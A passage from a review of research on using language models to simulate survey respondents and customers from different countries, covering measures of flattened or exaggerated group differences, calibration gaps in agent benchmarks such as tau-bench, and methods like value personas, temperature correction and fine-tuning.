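The measure also ignores the direction of the difference between countries. If the simulation in the invented example had swapped the two countries, with 40 percent saying yes in the first and 80 percent in the second, the score would still be 419 percent. Cheng and colleagues would not call that a caricature, because it doesn't exaggerate a real difference. A high score can therefore indicate either an exaggerated stereotype or a simple mistake.

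### Two opposite results for the country label

The experiment in 30 European countries seems to contradict this audit. With only a country label, its simulated country averages were much too close together, with about 22% of the real spread. The study of life satisfaction in 64 countries also compared averages and found flattening. Chae and colleagues found the opposite with the same kind of label.

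The measures could explain the disagreement. In the audit, all 300 simulated respondents from a country received the same prompt, which told the model to answer as an average human being from that country. Only chance could make their answers differ, so many may have chosen the same option. Such clustering produces a high JSD even when the averages barely differ.

Suppose that in one country 34, 28, 22 and 16 percent of people choose answers 1 to 4 on a four-point question, and that in another these percentages are reversed. The average answers are 2.2 and 2.8. In a simulation, everyone in the first country answers 2, while in the second 87 percent answer 2 and 13 percent answer 3. The gap between the averages shrinks from 0.6 to 0.13, or 22 percent of its real size, which is close to the European result. Yet the preservation score is almost 160 percent. On this score, two countries can look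 like caricatures even though their simulated people are all too alike.

The published error figures are consistent with this explanation. If all simulated people in a country choose the same answer, their JSD from the real population is 0.24 when 60 percent of real people chose that answer, and 0.40 when 40 percent did. The country-label prompts scored between 0.25 and 0.40 on the World Values Survey questions. These scores aren't proof, because answers that were spread out but wrong could produce them too. The two studies also used different models and questions, and European countries resemble one another more than Kenya resembles Australia. Calculating both measures on the same simulated answers would show how much of the conflict the bunching explains.

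### Groups within a country

Most evidence about groups within countries comes from the United States. The Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", simulated versions of survey respondents, against its own polls. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, as in the invented example of the young and the old. The errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults, according to *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026).

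Huang and Lee found a similar problem with Republicans. On the question about vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed Republicans' answers by 1.62 points on average and Democrats' by 0.60. Since Claude also predicted far too much distrust overall, it probably portrayed many Republicans as hostile to vaccines when they aren't.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and work to crime and values. The models made groups too similar on some topics and too different on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. For example, they removed differences in reported access to services but exaggerated other differences by education, sex and race. They were less accurate for people with less education or income, people without work, and racial and ethnic minorities. Using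 the survey's overall average for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group.

That baseline is harder to beat than it may appear because the overall average comes from real answers, while a model has to estimate both the general level of opinion and each group's distance from it. A model could correctly estimate that older people are 10 points more opposed to something and still do worse than the baseline because its estimates for all groups are 20 points too high.

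Bang and colleagues tested predictions of group differences separately by adding the difference a model predicted for a group to the real overall result. In one set of comparisons, the overall result alone was as informative as the answers of 11 real members of the group. Adding the differences predicted by GPT and Claude models raised this to between 14 and 65 members, even when the researchers asked about the group and the whole population separately. Asking about both together worked better still. When shown the overall result, the three smallest open models gave answers only as informative as those of 3 to 9 members, so repeating the overall result would have worked better. Strong models' predictions evidently contain useful information about group differences, which a comparison of raw answers can hide.

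Simulated respondents can still miss a real difference between groups or show one that doesn't exist. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) recorded its predictions before collecting the human answers. The simulation correctly predicted many group differences but failed on a question about how long people kept their windows open. City residents kept their windows open longer than county residents by 0.41 standard deviations, but the simulation showed almost no difference. Simulated Black respondents kept their windows open for less time than simulated White respondents, also by 0.41 standard deviations, when the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. The paper suggests that access to air conditioning may explain the real pattern.

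Errors like these can disappear in a national average. Hou and Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that a wrong mix of personas can cancel out wrong answers from each kind of persona. For instance, if a model makes city residents too liberal, a sample with too few of them may still give the right national average, but the difference between city and countryside will be wrong.

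### Opinions that fit together too neatly

A simulation can also match every group's answers to every question and still combine them into unrealistic people. A real person may oppose abortion but support gun control, or attend church but distrust its leaders. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared personas from 28 models with real Americans on 52 attitude questions. A persona's view on one issue predicted its other views much better than a real person's did. This resembles a caricature of individuals, because real people's opinions are more mixed.

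Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested how closely simulated people match individual real Americans. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, then measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated person and to the nearest other real person. Their score is the 95th percentile of the first set of distances divided by the 95th percentile of the second. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would.

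On World Values Survey questions, six models' personas scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where a lower score means a closer match to real respondents. A simple program that drew each answer at random from the real totals scored 1.16, even though the opinions of each person it invented were unrelated to one another. The program had the advantage of using the real totals, and stronger models such as GPT-5.4 came close to its score or beat it in some settings. No model beat a statistical method that also reproduced how answers to pairs of questions go together, which scored 1.04.

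Llama-3.3-70B's simulated people clustered around common combinations of answers, so real respondents with unusual views had no close counterpart. On a survey about American elections, GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3.5-9B more often had the opposite problem, simulating voters whose combinations of answers were far from those of any real respondent.

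## Simulated users from different countries in conversation with AI agents

A customer's conversation with an AI agent often runs to about 15 turns, with each message depending on the one before, whereas a survey question takes a single answer. If a model plays the customer badly, it changes what the agent does next, and the resulting score still counts for or against the agent.

### How a conversation becomes a score

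In *τ-bench*, the simulated customer and the agent each have information that the other lacks. The customer has a short instruction. In one task, the instruction is to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, or only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The agent has the shop's rules and a set of tools. It has to identify the customer, look up the order, find the replacements and get the customer's agreement.

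Each tool call reads or changes the shop's database. The agent passes only if the database ends up in the one state that the scoring program accepts and the agent has given the customer any facts the task requires. According to Yao and colleagues, earlier tests with live conversations relied on scripted users or paid crowdworkers.

How the customer writes can determine whether the agent passes. In an example from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a person returning an air purifier identified himself by typing "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". The return took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the same customer, it wrote complete, polite sentences and finished in three turns. An agent that handles fragments poorly might pass with the simulated customer and fail with the real one. A simulated customer's own mistake,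 such as forgetting the thermostat, can also make the agent fail because the program checks only the result.

*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) found that agents' rates of achieving the customer's goal differed by 15.8 percentage points across eight simulated customer types, such as "budget-conscious" and "error-prone". If a model plays Kenyans as more error-prone than they are, an agent will seem worse at serving Kenyans than it is. If the model plays everyone the same way, the test won't detect real differences between countries.

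### One simulated customer for four countries

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout. To measure how hard the retail tasks were, they ran each one five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. They replaced the customers' names with codes and removed descriptions of their manner.

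The researchers recruited about 40 people aged 18 to 34 in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States, they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with about 40 people in most age groups. Each participant wrote in English and played the customer in four of the 18 tasks, giving about 160 conversations per group.

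The researchers measured the calibration gap, the average difference between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and with real ones across the difficulty levels:

calibration gap = Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *sᵢ* is its success rate with simulated customers, and *wᵢ* is the share of the human conversations at that level. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If an agent succeeds on 0 percent of hard tasks and 100 percent of easy ones with simulated customers, but on 30 and 70 percent with people, both averages are 50 percent and the gap is still 30 points.

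| Group (ages 18–34) | Agent's success with people | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The success rate with simulated customers was 50 percent because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They compared every group with the same simulated customer, which had no nationality. The table therefore measures how well one default customer predicts results for different people, and it doesn't show how well GPT-4o plays Indians or Kenyans.

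The agent's success rate did not differ significantly between countries, but the difference between the two US dialect groups was larger and statistically significant. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent. The calibration gap was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points against 11.7. The overall US success rate of 45.2 percent was close to the rates for the other three countries, so a company that compared only countries would overlook the customers it served worst. The two groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't show that wording alone caused the difference.

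Conversations with people and with simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24.5 percent. For the simulated failures, the figures were 40.0 percent for the customer and 48.9 percent for the agent. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore underestimate how much confusion real customers bring. But the experiment may have caused some of that confusion, since people can easily overlook a condition when they act out someone else's shopping errand.

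### Adding a name and a city

Seshadri and colleagues then gave the simulated customer a nationality with lines such as "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India." They used 18 typical names per country and placed the Kenyans in Nairobi and the Nigerians in Lagos. Pawar and colleagues had found that a name alone can make a model presume a culture, but Seshadri and colleagues saw no obvious stereotypes or cultural references in their conversations. This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer exchanging a desk lamp has little reason to mention culture.

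The calibration gap nevertheless fell by 7.9 points for India, while it rose by 8.6 for Kenya and 0.5 for Nigeria. The improvement for India is ambiguous. The agent's success rate with simulated Indians rose from 50 to 55.6 percent, further from its 46.2 percent with real Indians. The gap shrank because the results at individual difficulty levels matched better, which doesn't show that the simulated customers behaved more like Indians.

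The simulated customers were also too polite. They used words such as "please", "thank you" and "sorry" in 39.2 percent of their turns, while real people used them in 19.9 percent. The rates for real Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians were all between 18 and 22 percent, so the simulated customers don't seem to be imitating the manners of any of these countries. The simulated customers also asked questions in 18.8 percent of turns, compared with 9.8 percent for real people overall and 4.3 percent for Nigerians.

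When the researchers told the simulated customer to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation, the gap fell by 6.2 points for India and 4.2 for Kenya. It rose by 1.0 points for Nigeria and 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English of all ages. For India, this instruction reduced the gap almost as much as giving the customer a name and a city, and it did not have the bad result that the local persona had for Kenya.

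### How much could be chance

Seshadri and colleagues report these gaps without margins of error. The estimates below are rough calculations based on the study's design and do not appear in the paper.

Spreading 160 conversations over six levels leaves about 27 per level. If the true success rate at a level is between 30 and 70 percent, the rate in a sample of 27 will differ from it by 7 to 8 points on average. The formula counts every difference as positive, so even a simulator that matched the true human rate at every level would show a gap of about 7 to 8 points by chance.

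Chance may also explain part of the differences between groups. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is roughly 4 points for each group's gap and more than 5 for the difference between two groups. The 5.9-point difference between India and young speakers of Standard American English could therefore easily be due to chance. The 8.6-point difference between the dialect groups is better supported because it is based on more than twice as many conversations per group and is about two and a half times its standard error.

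Another problem is that the researchers sorted the tasks using the same simulated runs that they then compared with people. A task that fails all five runs may be very hard, or it may be moderately hard and have failed every time partly by chance. Extreme results like these tend to be less extreme on new attempts, an effect known as regression to the mean. If the underlying success rates range evenly from 0 to 100 percent, tasks that failed all five runs should succeed about 14 percent of the time on new attempts, and tasks that passed all five about 86 percent. A perfect simulator would then show a gap of about 9 points from the sorting alone, and about 11 once sampling error is included. The reported gaps of 13.0 to 18.9 points are larger than that, but much less alarming than they would be if a perfect simulator showed no gap.

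The researchers found that the simulation was too pessimistic about hard tasks and too optimistic about easy ones. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The agent succeeded with people in the United States on 30.8 percent of the hardest tasks, about twice the rate expected from regression. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60 percent of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0 percent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 57 percent. But each level contained only three tasks, so one odd task could have a large effect.

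The experiments with new prompts are weaker still. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt because limiting politeness moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. But under the same assumption about underlying success rates, repeating the original test unchanged would also move about 11 tasks. The agent succeeded in about 50 of 90 conversations with simulated Indians, 46 with simulated Kenyans and 43 with simulated Nigerians, differences that chance could easily produce. Because the researchers sorted the tasks again after each change, the improvement for India and the deterioration for Kenya may be partly or entirely due to chance. They could easily check by sorting the tasks with one set of runs, comparing the simulated users with a fresh set, and running each prompt many more times.

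### Customers who behave like assistants

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* avoids most of this circularity by defining a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all 31 simulators tested. It also compares three groups of human participants, 451 people in total, with one another. Each group covered the same 165 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The calibration gap between human groups was 8.1 points, close to the estimate above for chance in a sample of that size. Among the simulators, the gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, 10.2 for GPT-5 and 17.2 for GPT-5.1. Some simulated customers thus predicted the agent's success almost as well as another group of people did.

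The simulated users behaved quite differently from people. The paper sorts the differences into four kinds: style, the amount of information given at once, expressions of doubt or certainty, and reactions to errors. Only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's turns were three words or shorter, compared with 29.0 percent of people's. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people. When the agent made a mistake, GPT-4o tended to suggest another approach politely, whereas one person whose agent had found the wrong flight booking just repeated "Wrong reservation".

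The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, in up to 77.8 percent of conversations compared with 63.6 percent. More capable models were not consistently more realistic. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, but the calibration gap grew from 18 to 29 points. The share of polite turns fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent, while expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human 6 percent.

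The taxonomy also covers how simulated users judge the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did and was more willing to use it again. The automatic score is also imperfect. Of the conversations it counted as failures, people considered 70.6 percent successful. They may have overlooked a wrong database entry, or the agent may have found an acceptable solution that the scoring program didn't recognize. Even a perfectly calibrated simulator would predict only this score, not customer satisfaction.

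All 451 participants lived in the United States, so the study can't show whether simulated customers make the test easier by the same amount for agents meant to serve customers in Lagos or Mumbai.

One likely cause of the unrealistic behaviour is assistant bias, a model's tendency to keep an assistant's helpful manner when it plays somebody else. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for it in Qwen 3.5 9B's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. They had the model reflect on each of 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted the average activations for the assistant's reflections from those for the user's to get a "user role vector", a direction in the activations that corresponds to being the user.

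Adding this vector to the activations while the model wrote made its requests shorter, more casual and less packed with information. Another model's ratings of how user-like the requests were rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5, while subtracting the vector lowered them to 1.05. This is good evidence that the assistant's manner has an identifiable basis inside the model, at least for a model this small.

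The vector works less well as a remedy. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7 percent of their messages to a maths tutor, compared with 39.4 percent for the unmodified simulated students and 57.2 percent for those with the vector at its strongest setting. The stronger the vector, the less clearly the simulated students showed the writing habits and ways of working in their individual profiles. Making a simulated Kenyan sound more like users in general may therefore obscure that person's individual traits.

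Jeong and colleagues also found that the user direction weakened as conversations went on, and more sharply when the prompt described the user's demographics. They did not test country labels, but if those have the same effect, a simulated Nigerian may sound like a customer at first and more like an assistant by the tenth message. A survey with one question per prompt would not reveal this change.

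### Describing how people write

A label doesn't specify how a person talks, so a researcher can describe the talk instead. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, borrowed this idea from sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, where a persona is a social type that people build through repeated choices of style. They wrote two versions of prompts for eight types of customer, such as the Anxious Inquirer and the Frustrated Complainer. One version used adjectives and example phrases. The other set a level from "none" to "high" for features such as hedging, questions, polite words and fillers like "um", and added rules against sounding like an assistant.

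They tested both versions with ten model set-ups and five customer-service agents, and analysed 4,103 conversations. One measure was the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas, where 0.5 is chance. With the feature levels, this probability rose from 0.45 to 0.64 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.57 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 5. The models also followed the intended levels more closely. Six of the ten set-ups improved, but the three Gemini ones and Gemma hardly changed, so the method's effect depends on which model family simulates the customer.

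The simulated customers did not always sound natural, even when they followed the prescribed style. Some began sentence after sentence with "um" or kept repeating "Thank you so much!" Konnelly and colleagues compared each simulated customer with its specification, not with real customers. The personas represented types of customer rather than nationalities.

The approach could still help simulate users from different countries. Instead of asking for a Nigerian customer, a developer could ask for one who asks questions in about 4 percent of turns, as Seshadri and colleagues' Nigerian participants did. The simulation would then not rely on what the model associates with Nigeria, but the developer would first need conversations with Nigerians, and would have to vary such rates so that the simulated customers didn't all write alike.

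### Leaving English

Seshadri and colleagues worked only in English, although many customers in the countries they studied would prefer another language. But simulated users can make more errors in other languages. In Nguyen, Adila and colleagues' *SEATauBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B played customers in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. A second model judged the simulated customer's rate of critical errors, those that departed from the task or ruined it, to be 21.0 percent in English, 22.2 to 28.1 percent when only the conversation was in another language, and 23.1 to 30.8 percent when the shop's rules and data were translated too. An agent's lower score in Thai may therefore partly reflect the simulated customer's errors.

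Native speakers judged the simulated callers more favorably in *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026), which tests voice agents in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. They had reviewed the language rules and voices beforehand. One Hindi caller, Rishika, speaks quickly and mixes Hindi with English, while another, Imran, speaks patiently with Urdu influences. In an audit of 180 calls, reviewers attributed the first critical error to the simulated caller in only five.

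The two results are hard to compare because the tests used different models as users and counted errors differently, and only one relied on human reviewers. Ray and colleagues also had no real callers. Native speakers can recognize an implausible caller but can't easily tell from simulated calls how often real callers hesitate, interrupt or give up.

Countries differ in naming conventions as well as manners. Agents in the voice test found the caller's record in 81 to 85 percent of English calls but only 26 to 56 percent of Korean ones. The Korean failures often occurred because the agents mistook the family name, which comes first in Korean, for the given name. Simulated callers who give Korean names in the Korean order expose this fault, which real customers would also meet. The test might have missed it if the developer had translated the conversation but kept American names.

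Poor localization can also create faults that real customers would never encounter. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted *τ-bench* to Japan with Japanese names, addresses and prices in yen, and compared it with a version made mainly by machine translation. In 342 attempts at the retail tasks with one agent, a judging model attributed 54 failures to the test itself in the machine-translated version and 4 in the adapted one. The translated tools still required English input, and the simulated customers gave their names in Japanese script while the database stored them in English. However, the judging model attributed more failures to the simulated customer in the adapted version, 36 compared with 14. Yano and colleagues suspect that the model playing the customer follows its guidelines less faithfully in Japanese than in English.

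### Asking for help with a wedding or a funeral

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) places simulated users in situations where culture matters much more than in retail tasks, across ten countries of East and Southeast Asia. The users belong to 58 groups defined by country and identity, such as Chinese Singaporeans who follow Taoist or Buddhist traditions. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father needs a hotel's written permission for a tea ceremony before a wedding. He mentions the hours first and the incense later, and the assistant has to identify the conflict with fire safety. The assistant receives only the messages, while a judging model also receives a list of taboos and the criteria for a good answer.

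GPT-5 mini played the users and judged 18 assistants, each in 14,610 conversations, half of them in English and half in local languages. It also came first among the assistants, with an average of 4.28 out of 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. To check for favouritism, 42 annotators matched to the regions and languages gave 1,250 conversations three ratings each. GPT-5 mini's scores were within one point of the annotators' consensus 90.1 percent of the time, while pairs of annotators were within one point of each other 87.5 percent of the time.

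This check supports using GPT-5 mini to judge conversations, but it gives much less evidence about how well GPT-5 mini simulates users. Tan and colleagues did not compare the simulated users with real people from the same groups seeking the same kind of help. The annotators read finished conversations from a version of the test in which the assistant could see the hidden guidance. They could judge whether a father's messages seemed plausible, but not whether Malaysian fathers usually ask such questions, mention incense so late or accept the assistant's first suggestion.

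The missing comparison matters most for the differences between groups. GPT-5 mini's scores as an assistant were lower for some minorities, such as Tamil Hindu and Indian Muslim users in Southeast Asia, and the range across identities was 0.165 points on the five-point scale. The assistant may help these people less well, but the same model also wrote their messages and may have made their requests less realistic or more difficult. Researchers could tell whether the assistant or the simulated user caused the lower scores if people from these groups brought their own problems to the same assistant and members of the same groups rated the answers.

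## Methods for making simulated people more faithful

A model given only a customer's name and city fills in the rest from its associations with the country. Describing each person more fully may help, depending largely on where the extra details come from.

### Details that a model invents

A census records age, sex and income but not tastes, habits or political views, so developers who want fuller personas often have a language model write the missing parts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the results. They drew 1,000 profiles per state from US census data on how age, sex, race and state go together. Six open models then expanded these profiles in three ways. The most restricted version added facts such as income and occupation, mostly chosen from the Census Bureau's categories. A looser version also added politics,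 lifestyle and leisure, and the freest was a life story.

The more of each persona the models had written, the further the simulated 2024 presidential vote moved toward the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the life stories and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state. Profiles with only census data came closest to the real result. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in training. It also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them.

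Personas with more invented detail also tended to prefer a less polluting but more expensive car, a humanities degree over a technical one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so this shift is not necessarily an error.

They suspect the tone of the personas is responsible. The life stories were the most positive and subjective, with many words like "love", "proud" and "community" and hardly any mention of hardship. A simpler mechanism probably contributes too. When a model invents the politics of a 50-year-old Texan, it draws on its own assumptions about such people, and the model that answers the survey then treats this guess as a fact. A life story contains dozens of invented details, and each one can introduce more of the model's default into the sample.

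Letting a model choose where personas come from can also skew which countries a sample covers. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) defined ten cultural variables, such as religiosity, trust and national pride. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B write one persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations of values and choose a plausible country for it. Personas from North America and Europe dominated, with the United States the most common country, and 21 percent of all personas worked in education or academia.

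Sampling complete records of real people avoids this problem and preserves realistic combinations of traits. If a researcher draws each trait separately, the sample may include someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance. Real records also give each country its own mix of people, unlike the detailed template that Chae and colleagues tested.

Personas with realistic backgrounds can still behave unrealistically. *Simulating Multipersona Cultural Interaction* tested NVIDIA's Nemotron Personas, a synthetic collection that follows census data. The personas reflected their backgrounds well, but in conversation they made things up, drifted out of character and behaved inconsistently across languages.

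### Personas made from people's values

Demographic facts only weakly predict what a person thinks, so Abels and colleagues built their personas from respondents' answers to the ten World Values Survey (WVS) items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which include happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God and national pride. A language model wrote one sentence beginning with "You" for every possible answer, and each persona consists of the ten sentences that match one respondent's answers. The simulated Ghanaian population therefore contains devout and distrustful people in about the same proportions and combinations as the Ghanaian survey sample.

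The wording of the sentences matters because models infer too much from them. A sentence saying that someone opposes homosexuality can make the persona conservative about everything, which resembles the overly neat opinions that Barrie and Cerina found. Abels and colleagues therefore told the model that wrote the sentences to guard against such inferences, and personas written without this instruction had larger errors. Whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences made no significant difference. A respondent's raw survey answers worked less well than sentences.

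The researchers tested 12 models: three sizes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and seven open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3 families. They chose nine places at the edge of the map (Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan) and added the United Kingdom as a typical Western country. The models answered 35 other WVS questions on topics from family to military rule.

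For most combinations of model and country, value personas gave more accurate national averages than naming only the country or describing people by their demographics. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts did badly, whereas those prompts already did fairly well for the United Kingdom. This substantially narrowed the gap between well and poorly represented countries. Adding nationality helped demographic personas a great deal but made only a modest difference to value personas. Much of the improvement from value personas appeared with only a few respondents per country.

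Some of the test questions nearly repeated information in the persona. A model given how important God is to someone can easily predict how important religion is to them and how often they attend services. This overlap can't explain all of the improvement, because value personas did better on most questions. But Abels and colleagues compared their method only with other prompts. A regression fitted to data from other countries could also predict answers from the same ten values, and regressions have outperformed language models in several of the studies described earlier.

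The ten items also don't work equally well everywhere. One of them measures whether people put freedom and participation ahead of order and economic security. Including it made the results more accurate for Japan and Sweden but less accurate for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

### Restoring lost variety

Even with value personas, the simulated answers varied much less than real ones. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's less likely answers more probable. On a rating scale, this also tends to pull the average toward the middle. Abels and colleagues add a second term that pulls it back:

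*q<sub>k</sub>* ∝ *p<sub>k</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup> · exp(*βr<sub>k</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's probability for answer *k*, *r<sub>k</sub>* is that answer's number on the scale, and *q<sub>k</sub>* is the corrected probability. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. A temperature *T* above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the answers. A positive *β* favours higher numbers, and a negative *β* favours lower ones. A computer searches for the value of *β* that restores the original average.

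Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 the probabilities in the first row of the table. Setting *T* = 2 takes the square root of each probability and divides it by the sum of the square roots, which lowers the average answer from 3.85 to 3.71. Setting *β* to about 0.18 brings the average back to 3.85.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 3.85 | 0.43 |
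| *T* = 2 only | 0 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 3.71 | 0.82 |
| *T* = 2 and *β* = 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 3.85 | 0.76 |

The researchers chose *T* for each question using human answers to all the other questions. The corrected answers varied about as much as people's did, and the national averages stayed the same by design.

That also means that a wrong average stays wrong. In the example, answer 1 still has a probability of zero for any choice of *T* and *β*, so the correction can't restore a view that a real minority holds if the model gives it no probability. The added variety is also random, so it makes each simulated person less predictable but doesn't make the model more accurate about who disagrees with whom.

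### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, fine-tuned seven open models on 46 countries' answers to 150 WVS questions. Each prompt named a country and gave a question with its answer options. The training penalty was

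loss = Σ *h<sub>i</sub>* log(*h<sub>i</sub>* / *m<sub>i</sub>*)

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the share of real people who chose option *i* and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the model's probability for it. The loss is zero only when the two distributions match, so a model can't minimise it by always giving the most common answer.

The researchers then tested the models on eight African countries they had left out, and on political questions that were not in the training data. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), so 1 is a perfect match. For the last column, the prompt named a randomly chosen country instead of the right one.

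| Test | Before | After | After, random country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |

The fine-tuned model did worse on new questions than on new countries. This is a serious weakness, since researchers would mostly want to simulate answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. The fine-tuned model still did better than the original on new questions, including those from a separate Pew Research Center survey.

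At least three quarters of each improvement remained when the prompt named a random country, so the training mostly taught the model how people anywhere tend to answer such questions. All the models, fine-tuned or not, also portrayed countries as more alike than they are.

It is unclear whether fine-tuning beats a simple average of the training countries. Cao and colleagues report that this average scored only 0.51 on familiar questions in Africa, but the figure looks wrong because a model told the wrong country scored 0.83, and such a model can hardly do better than a good average.

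Training on individual people's answers can make a model's simulated answers even less varied. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) wrote value-based profiles of about 60 words for World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries, then fine-tuned Tulu 3 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, on their answers to 15 questions and tested it on six others. The share of answers the model got exactly right rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64 to 50 percent of the human figure. It was 70 to 87 percent of the human figure in Western countries but only 11 percent in Nigeria.

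When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the fine-tuned model answered "never" for all 1,544 people. The average real answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving every person their country's most common answer would have been right 63.2 percent of the time. The model did worse, even though it had a profile of each person. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the most common answers came from the test data.

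Ziaei estimates that even an ideal guesser, giving one best guess per person from these profiles, would keep only about 31 percent of the spread in the human answers. The model kept even less for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it must have failed to reflect differences between people that the profiles showed.

Ziaei's experiment also provides good evidence that assistant training causes flattening. Before any of this training, the Llama model's answers varied more than people's, at 122 percent of the human spread, with practically no difference between Western and other countries. After the first stage, in which the model learns from example responses to instructions, the spread fell to 81 percent of the human level for Western countries and 43 percent for the others. Accuracy barely changed. However, the original model also needed a different prompt format, which may account for part of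 the change in spread.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers and restored almost none of the variety. Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1, which the method of Abels and colleagues can use, so the two findings are compatible. In a test on part of the data, using a different, less accurate model for 5 percent of the simulated people raised the overall spread from 51 to 62 percent, and Nigeria's from 13 to 36 percent. Some of that extra variety probably comes from the second model's mistakes.

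A badly chosen training goal can do more harm than a low temperature. Ziaei rewarded Qwen 3.5-9B for giving answers that were common in the person's country, and the spread of its answers fell from 73 to 21 percent of the spread in human answers. Under this rule, a model gets the highest reward by always giving the most common answer.

Czolgowski and Iyasele also trained their models on the most common answers. Bielik at least became more accurate for the Americans whose answers it was trained on. But after Qwen3-4B was trained on about 1,000 answers from five groups of Chinese people, its average error for those groups on the question about God rose by 14 percent, while its error for Americans fell by 13.5 percent.

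Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen, with 4 billion parameters to Bielik's 11 billion, may be too small to learn from so little data. Alternatively, neither model may have learned much about the people in its training data. Both models' answers move toward higher numbers in the published examples, although one trained on Americans and the other on Chinese people. Higher numbers are more accurate for religious Americans and less accurate for mostly secular Chinese people, so a general tendency to give higher answers could produce both results.

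### Agents built from interviews

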